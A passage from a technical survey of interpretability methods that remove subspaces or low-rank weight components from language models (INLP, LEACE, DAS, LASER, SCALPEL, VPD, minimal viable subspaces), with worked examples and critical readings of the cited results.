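2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and continue until none beats always guessing the most common class.

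INLP outputs a single projector that removes every direction it finds. In the example, the first round removes (1, −1) and the second removes (1, 1). Together these removals delete the whole space, even though removing the first axis would have been enough.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors in 35 rounds of projection, cutting a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference of class means protects about as well against linear classifiers and disturbs the remaining relations between words less.

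*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean, which explains why a single projection succeeds. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. For the usual convex losses, spreading points around that mean cannot lower the average loss, so the classifier does no better than if every point sat at its class mean. If the means are equal, it cannot tell the classes apart.

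LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest edit, in average squared distance, that makes the means equal. It subtracts the overall mean and whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part that correlates with the labels, reverses the whitening and subtracts that part from the original activation. For two classes with mean difference δ and covariance matrix Σ, the procedure reduces to

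r(x) = x − δ · [δ^T Σ^{-1}(x − m)] / [δ^T Σ^{-1} δ]

The vector Σ^{-1}δ is the direction of the least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe's direction to measure how much to remove, and subtracts that amount along the difference of class means. In the example, LEACE moves every point by exactly 1.

| Mean-preserving removal | True statements | False statements | Average squared change | Best linear accuracy |
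|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3), (3, 1) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | 0 | 100% |
| Probe direction | (4.5, 3.5), (2.5, 1.5) | (3.5, 2.5), (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 75% |
| Two rounds of INLP | (3, 2), (3, 2) | (3, 2), (3, 2) | 3 | 50% |
| Difference of means | (3, 3), (3, 1) | (3, 3), (3, 1) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (4, 3), (2, 1) | (4, 3), (2, 1) | 1 | 50% |

LEACE measures along one direction and subtracts along another, so it is an oblique projection and generally does not have the form I − UU^T. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations have zero mean and vary equally in all directions, the two directions coincide and LEACE becomes plain ablation.

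The guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when the two classes have equal means, a linear score may still rank their members better than chance. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, one such classifier still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

The choice of erasure method can change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed part-of-speech information (18 classes, such as noun and verb) from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully erasing the information, and did the most damage at layer 6. The LEACE method deleted 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. The LEACE result is better evidence about parts of speech, since INLP removed nearly half of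 the space along with them.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It needs no labels when applied to raw activations, but the directions it finds may be unrelated to the task. When applied to class averages, it can find a property that spans several dimensions.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses subspace ablation to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 vectors, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The vectors form a twisting curve in this six-dimensional subspace. A linear probe can predict the count almost perfectly from the residual stream, but removing one direction would leave the curve's other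 five dimensions. Ablating the subspace at one early layer had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The paper warns that a PCA subspace can also contain unrelated features in superposition, but this is less of a concern here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves less room for other features to share its directions.

### Learning the subspace from the model's behaviour

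Labels reveal what the activations correlate with, but not what the model uses. DAS chooses a subspace by its effect on the output instead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes on the way to its answer. They run the model on a base input and a source input, and copy the source's component in the subspace into the base activation:

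h_base → h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

This is the same as mean-preserving ablation, except that the source activation replaces m. If the subspace holds the variable, the output should change as the hypothesis predicts. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the space. It optimizes the rotation so that swapping the first k coordinates gives the predicted output as often as possible.

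One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. It rotates the two inputs by 20°, adds the resulting hidden values and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying p from (1, 1) to (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying the first hidden value gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20°, copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true". The network therefore stores p along a direction that involves both hidden values.

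In a larger network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, the best DAS subspaces gave the predicted output for 100% of swaps. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. However, such a flexible search can find subspaces that appear meaningful by chance. In networks with random weights, DAS scored no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Even a perfect score can be misleading. A subspace in BERT seemed to store whether one word's meaning implied another's, but Geiger and colleagues could split it almost perfectly into parts that store the identities of the two words.

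Standard DAS needs the researcher to choose the rank. *Boundless DAS*, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it together with the rotation.

Kean and Boix-Adsera optimise a basis directly, without labels or a hypothesised variable. They look for the rank-k subspace that best preserves the model's answers when they ablate everything outside it. At each step, a QR decomposition converts a trainable d × k matrix into k orthonormal columns, which form U. Adam then adjusts the matrix to reduce the KL divergence between the predictions of the intact and ablated models. Each search takes 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step, and repeating it at different ranks shows how small the subspace can be. The search optimises only for preserving the answers when everything else is ablated, so it does not guarantee that ablating the subspace itself will impair the model.

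### Ablating the write or the stream

Researchers can apply a projector either to what one layer adds or to the whole residual stream. Writing f for the layer's write f_l(x_l), they can split it into the part inside the subspace and the part outside:

f = Pf + (I − P)f

Suppose that the stream entering a layer is x = (4, 1), the layer writes f = (1, 2), and the subspace is again the first axis. Plain ablation then gives:

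| Intervention | Stream after the layer | In the example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + f | (5, 3) | Nothing |
| Whole-layer removal | x | (4, 1) | Pf and (I − P)f |
| Ablating the write | x + (I − P)f | (4, 3) | Pf |
| Ablating the stream | (I − P)(x + f) | (0, 3) | Px and Pf |

Ablating the write deletes one of the two terms that whole-layer removal deletes, so it is a smaller version of removing the layer. Ablating the stream also deletes Px, the contribution from before the layer, so it is not a smaller version of layer removal. In the example, ablating the stream moves it by 5, while removing the whole layer moves it by only 2.2.

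The two sites can give opposite results. If a layer writes nothing into the subspace, ablating its write there has no effect, but ablating the stream may delete information that later layers need. If a layer exactly cancels what was in the subspace, so that Pf = −Px, plain ablation of the stream has no effect because the component is already zero, but ablating the write or removing the layer restores Px.

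The difference is clearest when the subspace is the entire space (P = I). Ablating the stream then sets it to zero, while ablating a layer's write amounts to skipping the layer. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) zeroes either the attention writes or the MLP writes in blocks of three layers, to test how well a probe near the end of a vision-language model can still read distances in an image. The main analysis does not zero both, because the three layers would then pass the stream through unchanged.

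### One layer or every layer

Ablating a subspace of the residual stream at one layer removes it only at that depth. Later layers can write the information back into the subspace, drawing on other directions or other tokens, so the ablation may have little effect even if the model uses that information.

To prevent this, researchers can ablate the direction throughout the network. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies a direction linked to giving up a correct answer under pressure, and projects it out of the residual stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP in every layer. The ablation also affects the model's first answer, before any pressure, so the analysis compares only questions that the model first answers correctly both with and without it. As a negative control, the experiment also ablates a direction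 that had failed an earlier validation test. If this changed the model's behaviour too, it would suggest that the ablation disturbs models in some general way.

*LEACE* instead fits a separate eraser for each layer, a method called concept scrubbing. The erasers have to be fitted in order, because erasing at one layer changes the activations at the next. Each eraser edits its layer's normalised input. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. An older eraser, SAL, which also removes linear information but ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24.

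That is worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting tokens from their frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use frequencies, so some of the damage must have another cause. LEACE had the same problem in Pythia-6.9B, where it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, compared with 2.66 for token frequencies.

Researchers can also choose which tokens to ablate. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated a single sentiment direction while a model classified sentences from film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating the direction only at commas caused nearly half of this loss, which suggests that the model collects the sentiment of earlier words at those tokens.

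### Removing a model's representation of a tree

Earlier studies had linked properties such as truth, and behaviours such as refusing requests, to a few directions. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for a more complex structure, a tree that the model has to navigate. In their prompts, they showed trees of three or seven numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, gave exactly the right path 88.5% of the time.

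Dawes and colleagues recorded the activations at the node numbers in each answer and reduced them to ten principal components, which kept about 90% of the variance at most layers. They trained two probes in this reduced space. The distance probe is a 5 × 10 matrix B, trained so that ‖Bx_i − Bx_j‖ matches the number of steps between nodes i and j. The depth probe is a single direction, fitted by ridge regression, that predicts a node's distance from the root. They mapped both probes back to the full space and orthonormalized their combined directions, which gave a subspace of rank 6. They then replaced the residual stream x at layer 31 with (I − P)x on every forward pass, where P is the projection onto this subspace, and had the model redo problems it had originally solved.

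Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the top six principal components of the model's activations over its whole chain of thought. Removing the top six components of the node activations reduced accuracy somewhat more, and zeroing the entire stream reduced it to zero. But removing the rank-6 subspace changed the scores of the answer tokens more than zeroing the stream did, so a large change in scores does not always mean a large loss of accuracy.

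The experiment shows that the subspace matters for the task, but it doesn't show that this is because the subspace encodes the tree. The probes and the node components come from nearly the same ten dimensions, and any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions. Random subspaces are a weaker control, because six random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions contain very little of the activations' variance.

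Dawes and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K maths problems. They used another language model to label which steps of a solution depended on which, then fitted new probes to the resulting graphs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the problems it had originally solved.

| Removed from the stream | 14B reasoning model | 14B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 2.75 | 6.23 |
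| Depth direction | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance subspace | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The reasoning model had solved about 364 of 400 problems. It lost about 20 of those answers when the distance subspace was removed and about 10 when the random one was. Removing depth as well as distance did less damage than removing distance alone, which also suggests that these differences are within the noise. The chat model's result is much clearer, with about 103 answers lost for the distance subspace and 19 for the random one. Dawes and colleagues attribute its larger losses to more fragile computation, not to a stronger representation of the hierarchy.

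Keeping more principal components made the probes more accurate but the ablation less effective. Ablation changed the answer scores much less with 50 components than with 10. This fits the finding in *Pretty Linear Liars* that a probe can predict better by using components that have little influence on the model.

An ablation that changes which questions a model gets right, but not how many, will look harmful if the test includes only questions the model originally got right. This happened in a test on HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. On 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, the reasoning model originally got 33 right. After the ablation it still got 17 of these right, compared with 24 after a random ablation. But it also got 16 questions right that it had previously got wrong, so its total stayed at 33.

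## Removing low-rank parts of the weights

The methods in the previous section edit activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. Researchers can also delete directions from a weight matrix, which changes every later forward pass at every token. A matrix W maps an input vector a to an output Wa, so the projector can multiply W on the right, where it acts on the input, or on the left, where it acts on the output.

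| Edit | New output | What the edit removes |
|---|---|---|
| W → (I − P)W | (I − P)Wa | Everything the matrix writes into the subspace, whichever part of the input caused it |
| W → W(I − P) | W(a − Pa) | The matrix's response to the part of the input in the subspace, wherever that response goes |

P differs in size between the two edits if the matrix's input and output have different dimensions. For example, an MLP's output matrix in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so a direction removed from its input has 3,072 entries and one removed from its output has 768.

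### One term of a write

For a single direction u, P = uu^T. Multiplying out the input-side edit gives W(I − uu^T)a = Wa − Wu(u^T a). Since u^T a is just the number u·a, the difference that the edit makes is

Wa − W(I − uu^T)a = (Wu)(u·a)

The vector Wu depends only on the weights, and the input a determines only its coefficient, u·a. If u_1, …, u_n are perpendicular unit vectors that span the input space, the full output is the sum of the n terms (Wu_i)(u_i·a). The weight edit deletes one of these terms, while removing the whole component deletes all n.

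Deleting a term from the weights can leave some output along the direction that term wrote to, whereas projecting that direction out of the output removes all of it. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let a = (3, 1), so that Wa = (7, 1). With u = (1, 0), Wu is (2, 0) and u·a is 3, so the edit deletes (6, 0) and leaves (1, 1). Projecting out the first axis would leave (0, 1). The results differ because the second input entry also contributes to the first output entry, and the input-side edit keeps that contribution. If the two contributions have opposite signs, deleting one can increase the magnitude of the output along that axis.

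The identity describes a component's write exactly only if W is the last matrix before the residual stream, such as an MLP's output matrix. Editing an MLP's input matrix deletes a term before the nonlinear function, so the write can change in other ways. The edit also zero-ablates the term. To keep the term's average instead, researchers can add the mean of u·a times Wu to the component's bias.

Applying (I − P) to one layer's output matrices does not remove what other layers write to the subspace. Applying it to every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding, keeps the stream's component in the subspace at zero at every depth. This has the same effect as applying (I − P) to the stream after every write.

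### Singular directions and learned masks

The identity works for any u, but singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies particularly convenient ones. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one maps,

W = Σ σ_i v_i u_i^T

where the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v_i. Each map reads the amount of the input along u_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i and writes the result along v_i. Since no other map writes along v_i, deleting the term and projecting v_i out of the output now give the same result.

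Ahmad and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 Small in this way to learn the masks mentioned earlier. For each head, they combined the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, and separately the value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. They gave every singular direction a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, froze the model's weights and trained the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σ m_i

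Here p is the intact model's prediction, p_M is the masked model's, and λ sets the penalty for keeping directions. In the query–key matrices, a mask of 0 sets a term to zero. Elsewhere, it replaces the term with the value it takes on a corrupted prompt, one with a small change that alters the right answer, so the method is a form of counterfactual ablation.

The three tasks tested were indirect object identification, completing a range of years with a later year ("The siege lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13"), and choosing a pronoun ("So Anna is a good friend, isn't").

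| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and intact | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 0.23 | – | 33% |

The pronoun result is strong. The low match on the greater-than task does not necessarily mean the masked model is wrong, because a prompt like the one above has 85 correct endings and the model may produce a different one. Still, the low match does not support the paper's claim that the impact on performance is minimal.

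Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) is one of the name-copying heads in which Ahmad and colleagues found several functions. One direction in its query–key matrix responds 20–25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to later ones. Another separates names, which average +3.5, from actions such as "went" and "gave", which average −4.4. A third responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. For example, "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. The trained masks for these directions were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97. Ahmad and colleagues inferred the functions from what activates each direction, not from removing them one at a time, so the labels are only interpretations.

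They did intervene on directions in the pronoun task. On prompts about men, they replaced the activations' component along each gender-related direction with its average on prompts about women, and vice versa. This turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". To reverse all the "she" predictions, they had to make the changes five times larger, which takes the activations well outside their normal range.

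A direction can have a large singular value and still matter little to a task. The top direction of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.1 and promotes words like "her" and "herself", but its mask is almost zero. The component along it averages 0.755 on male prompts and 0.774 on female ones, so it writes about 17 units for both. In head 10.9, a direction with a singular value of only 9.2 writes −2.5 units on male prompts and +6.0 on female ones, and its mask is 1.

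The first direction has almost the same value on the corrupted prompt as on the original, so a near-zero mask on it changes almost nothing. Deleting the direction from the weights may still be unsafe, because that would remove the 17 units and could shift every prediction away from "her".

### LASER: removing the smallest components

The best-known early result in weight-space ablation is that removing part of a weight matrix can improve a model's performance. Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth is in There* (December 2023). They chose one weight matrix, kept the SVD terms with the largest singular values and deleted the rest. For each model and dataset, they used a fifth of the data to search for the best matrix, layer and amount to cut, then tested on the remainder.

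In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, cutting the input matrix of the last layer's MLP to about 1% of its full rank raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% on CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts such as a person's mother tongue. This took no retraining, and perplexity on general text rose only from 4.8 to 5.0. Llama-2-7B improved from 44.8% to 63.4% on a test of reasoning about what people believe, but gained only two points on CounterFact. GPT-J didn't improve on HotPotQA, a set of questions with longer answers.

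Sharma and colleagues report that the gains typically come from MLP input matrices in later layers. This is true of Llama-2, where all eight of the best cuts were in layers 24 to 30 of 32, and broadly true of GPT-J. But in the third model, RoBERTa, five of the eight were in the first four of its 12 layers. The best layer also differed between tasks, so the search did not find one place that stores noise for all of them.

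On the tasks where cutting helped, removing the layer completely could also beat the intact model, but it did worse than keeping a low-rank version of the matrix. So the few largest terms were useful, and the many small ones did net harm on those tasks. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero in GPT-J's later MLPs also raised its accuracy on CounterFact, so low rank is not essential to the improvement.

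Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the small terms in the matrix to see what those terms contribute. On questions whose answers LASER had corrected, the model produced either common words like "the" and "of" or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that these conflicting responses combine to outweigh the right answer. Most of the facts that LASER recovered appear rarely in the training data.

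Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a more specific explanation. They argue that MLPs learn which words commonly follow others, while attention learns to use the wider context, and that LASER weakens the common continuations. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", LASER changed the predictions of the model Pythia-1B as follows:

| Next word | Intact | After LASER |
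|---|---|---|
| "the" | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| "Spain" | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| "a" | 6.9% | 0.2% |

The same effect appears in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. In these sequences, a trigger token was followed half the time by a target token, which the model had to infer from the sequence, and half the time by a generic token, which was the same in every sequence. After the trigger, the trained model correctly gave the generic token a probability of about 50%. With its second MLP removed, it gave the target about 98%, because the second layer's attention had learned to focus on earlier appearances of the target and ignore the generic token. In a variant with no MLPs, the association between the trigger and the generic token occupied a rank-one subspace of the attention's value matrix, and low-rank truncation could filter it out when the generic token was rare enough.

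If this explanation is right, part of LASER's gain comes from how the benchmarks score answers. "The" is a good continuation of "Madrid is located in", since the next words could be "the centre of Spain", but CounterFact counts it as wrong. Suppressing "the" raises the score without adding knowledge of geography, and makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as the rise in perplexity shows. The same may apply to guessing a person's gender from a biography. LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy on that task from 70.9% to 97.5%, although the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct words fell.

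A follow-up that shares an author with LASER also found that the format of the questions matters. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, replaced the search through every layer with a calculation from 100 examples. If G is the gradient of the loss L with respect to W, the effect of slightly changing one singular value is

∂L/∂σ_i = v_i^T G u_i

They used these derivatives to choose which matrices to cut, and also split each matrix into blocks of rows and computed a separate SVD for each block. They report speedups of up to 52 times and accuracy gains of up to 24.6 percentage points. They think 100 examples are enough because the cut mainly adapts the model to the prompt style, which is the same throughout a dataset. Their selection rule is odd as written, because it cuts where the derivatives are most negative, but a negative derivative means that increasing the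 singular value would lower the loss.

### SCALPEL: training an edit to break one ability

SVD fixes the candidate directions before anyone specifies a task. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, instead train a low-rank change to the weights that damages a chosen ability. They use LoRA adapters, a standard tool for fine-tuning, which leave the original matrix W in place and add a product of two thin matrices:

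W → W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is 2, so each adapter reads two directions of its input and writes two directions of output, and α is a scaling factor set to 16. The adapters can go on all seven weight matrices of a layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. For a prompt with one correct and one wrong answer, the main part of the loss is

log p(correct) − log p(wrong)

Three penalties discourage other changes. The most important one penalises the squared size of what the adapters add to the activations on samples of general text. The other two keep the adapter weights small and sparse.

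Fu and colleagues compared SCALPEL with eight existing methods on Llama-3.2-1B, which has a perplexity of 11.1 when intact. Every method could modify only ten components. For each task, the table compares SCALPEL with the existing method that reduced accuracy most.

| Target task | SCALPEL: accuracy lost | Perplexity | Strongest alternative | Accuracy lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
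| Indirect object | 0.43 | 11.2 | Causal tracing | 0.38 | 104 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | Mutual information | 0.18 | 12.3 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | Difference of means | 0.18 | 27.1 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | Difference of means | 0.25 | 16.6 |
| Analogies | 0.20 | 11.1 | Causal tracing | 0.11 | 15.3 |

Causal tracing corrupts the model's input and then restores activations one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer. On the indirect-object task, removing the components it selected reduced accuracy almost as much as SCALPEL did, but it also reduced the model's average score on 24 other tasks from 0.50 to 0.04. With SCALPEL, that average only fell to 0.49.

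The accuracy difference between the two methods means little because the test sets were small. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, and Fu and colleagues tested on a tenth of them. With 40 test questions, drops of 0.43 and 0.38 correspond to 17 and 15 fewer correct answers. The perplexity difference is far too large to dismiss for this reason, but it doesn't show that low-rank removal is more precise than removing components.

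One reason is that the alternatives only located important components, which Fu and colleagues then corrupted with noise rather than removed. Noise can insert false information. SCALPEL's loss also rewarded preserving general text, while none of the alternatives included training to do so. A fairer test would replace whole components with their means, or train changes to whole components under the same penalty. The choice of alternative also matters. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each component, lowered accuracy by 0.30 at a perplexity of 19.7, a much better trade-off than causal tracing's.

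Another problem is that the adapter SCALPEL adds need not match anything the model was using. Suppose a component writes +5 along a direction that favours the right name. An adapter can read another feature of the same prompts and write −5 along the same direction. Accuracy drops because the adapter cancels the component's output, but the original computation continues. A true input-side ablation would make the edited matrix return zero for every direction that the adapter reads, that is, (W + (α/r)BA)A^T = 0. Researchers could check this condition directly, but Fu and colleagues do not report doing so. They do acknowledge that the rank-2 subspace need not be the unique or smallest one that causes the ability.

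The loss also rewards the model for preferring the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues want the model to be equally unsure between the two answers, but the loss keeps falling after their probabilities are equal. In one example, the correct name initially led by 31 percentage points, and after training the wrong name led by 22. A model that reliably picks the wrong name can still tell the names apart. In a wider test on 24 abilities, accuracy in arithmetic fell from 100% to 0%. If that test also compared two answers, a model that had lost the ability would have scored about 50%.

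That wider test, on the instruction-tuned version of the model, also shows that selectivity varies greatly. Damaging arithmetic left perplexity unchanged at 11.1, but damaging language generation raised it to 50.6. Training against common sense reduced the average score across the 24 tasks from 0.50 to 0.38, while training against spatial reasoning slightly improved accuracy on that skill.

Fu and colleagues found that adapters of rank 4 and 8 generally removed less of an ability than those of rank 2, and take this as evidence that abilities occupy few dimensions. On the indirect-object task, for example, ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 reduced accuracy by 0.28, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.25. But a rank-8 adapter can represent every change that a rank-2 adapter can, so its weaker result must come from the training. If α stayed at 16, the multiplier α/r fell from 8 at rank 2 to 2 at rank 8, which alone could weaken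 the edit. The successful rank-2 edits still show that changing a few dimensions per matrix is enough to disrupt these tasks.

### Finding removable parts before choosing a task

Ahmad and colleagues' masks and SCALPEL both start from a task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, describes adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits a model's weights into removable parts before researchers study what each part does.

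Like SVD, VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one maps, each with a direction it reads and a direction it writes. But the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more maps than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate functions that the model stores in superposition. It learns the maps through the following steps:

1. A separate network estimates how important each map is for the current token, from 0 to 1.
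2. The method scales each map by a factor between its importance and 1. A map with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be kept, weakened or removed.
3. It chooses some of these factors at random, and others by searching for the combination that most changes the model's output.
4. Training keeps the output close to the original under all these ablations, while pushing the importance values down.

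The search in step 3 is meant to detect parts that cancel each other. If one map writes +3 along a direction and another writes −3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes them together would classify both as unimportant. Removing just one would leave an error of 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 maps, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training, and an average token needed 205. When the less important maps were scaled down at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. After 20 steps of the adversarial search, the KL divergence was still fairly low at 0.83, but after 160 steps it reached 25, so the search could still find damaging combinations of maps that the method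 had labelled unimportant.

Removing individual maps nevertheless had specific effects:

- **Attention to recent tokens.** Removing one map from the query matrix of the second layer greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing any of the other query maps had little effect on average attention. A function like this would be hard to isolate by removing heads, because it spans several of them.
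- **Pronouns.** After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 58.6%. Without one map in the last layer's attention output, its top prediction became "his".
- **Brackets.** After "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with a probability of 54.7%. Removing one map from the third layer's MLP reduced this to 24.3%, removing one from the fourth layer's MLP reduced it to 15.8%, and removing both reduced it to 4.6%. The model shifted to other symbols such as ")", so it apparently still registered an open bracket but no longer which kind.

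The bracket example also shows why the size of an effect can mislead. In the last layer, removing all but one of the relevant attention-output maps lowered the probability of ">" only slightly, to 49.8%. Removing the last map as well essentially destroyed the prediction. Braun and colleagues think this map mainly keeps activations at their usual size, so the damage is little evidence that the map has a specific role in handling brackets.

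Their results also cast doubt on small sets of directions found by masking, like those in GPT-2 Small. For the princess prompt, they searched for the fewest maps that could produce "her" with all the others switched off. Six were enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than in the intact model. But when an adversarial search could partly switch the others back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. Requiring some robustness to that search increased the set from six maps to 150. The six can produce the answer alone because the maps that favour other answers are off, unlike in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues trained their masks without an adversarial search. Their 3–9% of directions are therefore enough to approximate the model's predictions when the rest take corrupted values, but the true computation may involve many more.

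A trained edit can work better than a manual edit to parts found in advance. Braun and colleagues changed the write direction of a single map so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They compared this with LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They chose emoticons because a few maps seemed to handle nothing else, so a typical ability would probably be harder to edit by hand.

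## When a few directions are a more precise target than a layer

The main reason to remove a few directions instead of a whole layer is to do less damage to the layer's other functions. Suppose a layer writes the sum of two vectors, a + b, and later layers use a to judge arguments and b to do arithmetic. Skipping the layer deletes both vectors, but projecting out the direction of a leaves b intact if the two are orthogonal. Scaling down the layer's output doesn't isolate a either, because it shrinks both vectors by the same factor.

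Ablating a subspace is more precise than removing a layer only if the subspace is small, overlaps little with the directions that other functions use, and is the right one for the target. Size matters because projecting out k random directions in a d-dimensional space removes, on average, k/d of an unrelated vector's squared length. This is negligible for two directions out of 4,096 but about 10% for 400.

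Ablating even a tiny subspace can harm features that overlap with it. Let a and b be unit vectors whose cosine is c. If only b is present, ablating a reduces a later layer's reading along b from 1 to 1 − c². The reduction is 0.02% for a cosine of 1/64, which is typical of unrelated features, and 25% for a cosine of 0.5. The change is larger if a and b usually occur together, because a also contributed c to the original reading. With c = 0.3, the reading falls from 1.3 to 0.91, or by 30%. For whole subspaces, researchers often report the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which are the angles between the most closely aligned pairs of directions in the two subspaces. The average is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical.

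The hardest condition to check is that the search found the right subspace. A search can miss directions the model uses, so the ablation removes too little, or include directions that other functions depend on, so the ablation removes too much.

### A subspace for judging arguments

Kean and Boix-Adsera's minimal viable subspace (MVS) method is a clear example of selective low-rank ablation. It looks for the lowest-rank subspace that a model can keep at one layer, with everything else there ablated, and still do a task. They run the search described earlier at several ranks, score each result by its recovery (1 minus the relative drop), and choose the lowest-rank subspace whose recovery reaches a set threshold. Its rank is only an upper bound on what the task needs, because the search may miss a smaller solution. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a single coordinate of the stream carries 99.98% of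 the variance from layer 6 onwards, and the search stalled at layers 6 to 14. When they kept two such coordinates inside the subspace at layer 6 and optimised only the remaining directions, the KL divergence fell from about 0.67 to 0.003. Without that change, the failed search would have looked like evidence that the task needs more dimensions there.

In Kean and Boix-Adsera's task, the model judges one-step arguments. It reads a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and answers 1 if the conclusion follows or 2 if it doesn't. "If the lamp is old, it is green. The lamp is green. Therefore, it is old" is invalid, because lamps that aren't old may be green too. The fact can affirm or deny either half of the rule, which gives two valid forms and two invalid ones. Half of the 10,720 arguments in the full set are valid, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. They tested each subspace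 on three sets of 256 arguments. One had new content, another used phrasings absent from the search, and the third replaced the content words with invented ones.

The smallest sufficient rank fell with depth and reached two in the middle layers. For the ablation test, they used a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over both models, accuracy on the three sets was 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97 before the ablation, and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51 after it. The first relative drop is therefore

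(0.99 − 0.51) / (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.98

and the other two are 1.00 and 0.98. With 256 questions per set, the difference from 1 is well within sampling error, so the ablation removed practically all of the measured ability.

Ablating the subspace did not affect most other abilities. Accuracy did not change on general knowledge, recalling words from a list, naming the ink colour of a colour word, or multiplying single digits, and predictions on ordinary text stayed close to the intact model's. When Kean and Boix-Adsera instead kept the subspace and ablated the rest, the models still judged 96–99% of the arguments correctly, but they fell to chance or below on these control tasks, and their predictions on ordinary text changed greatly.

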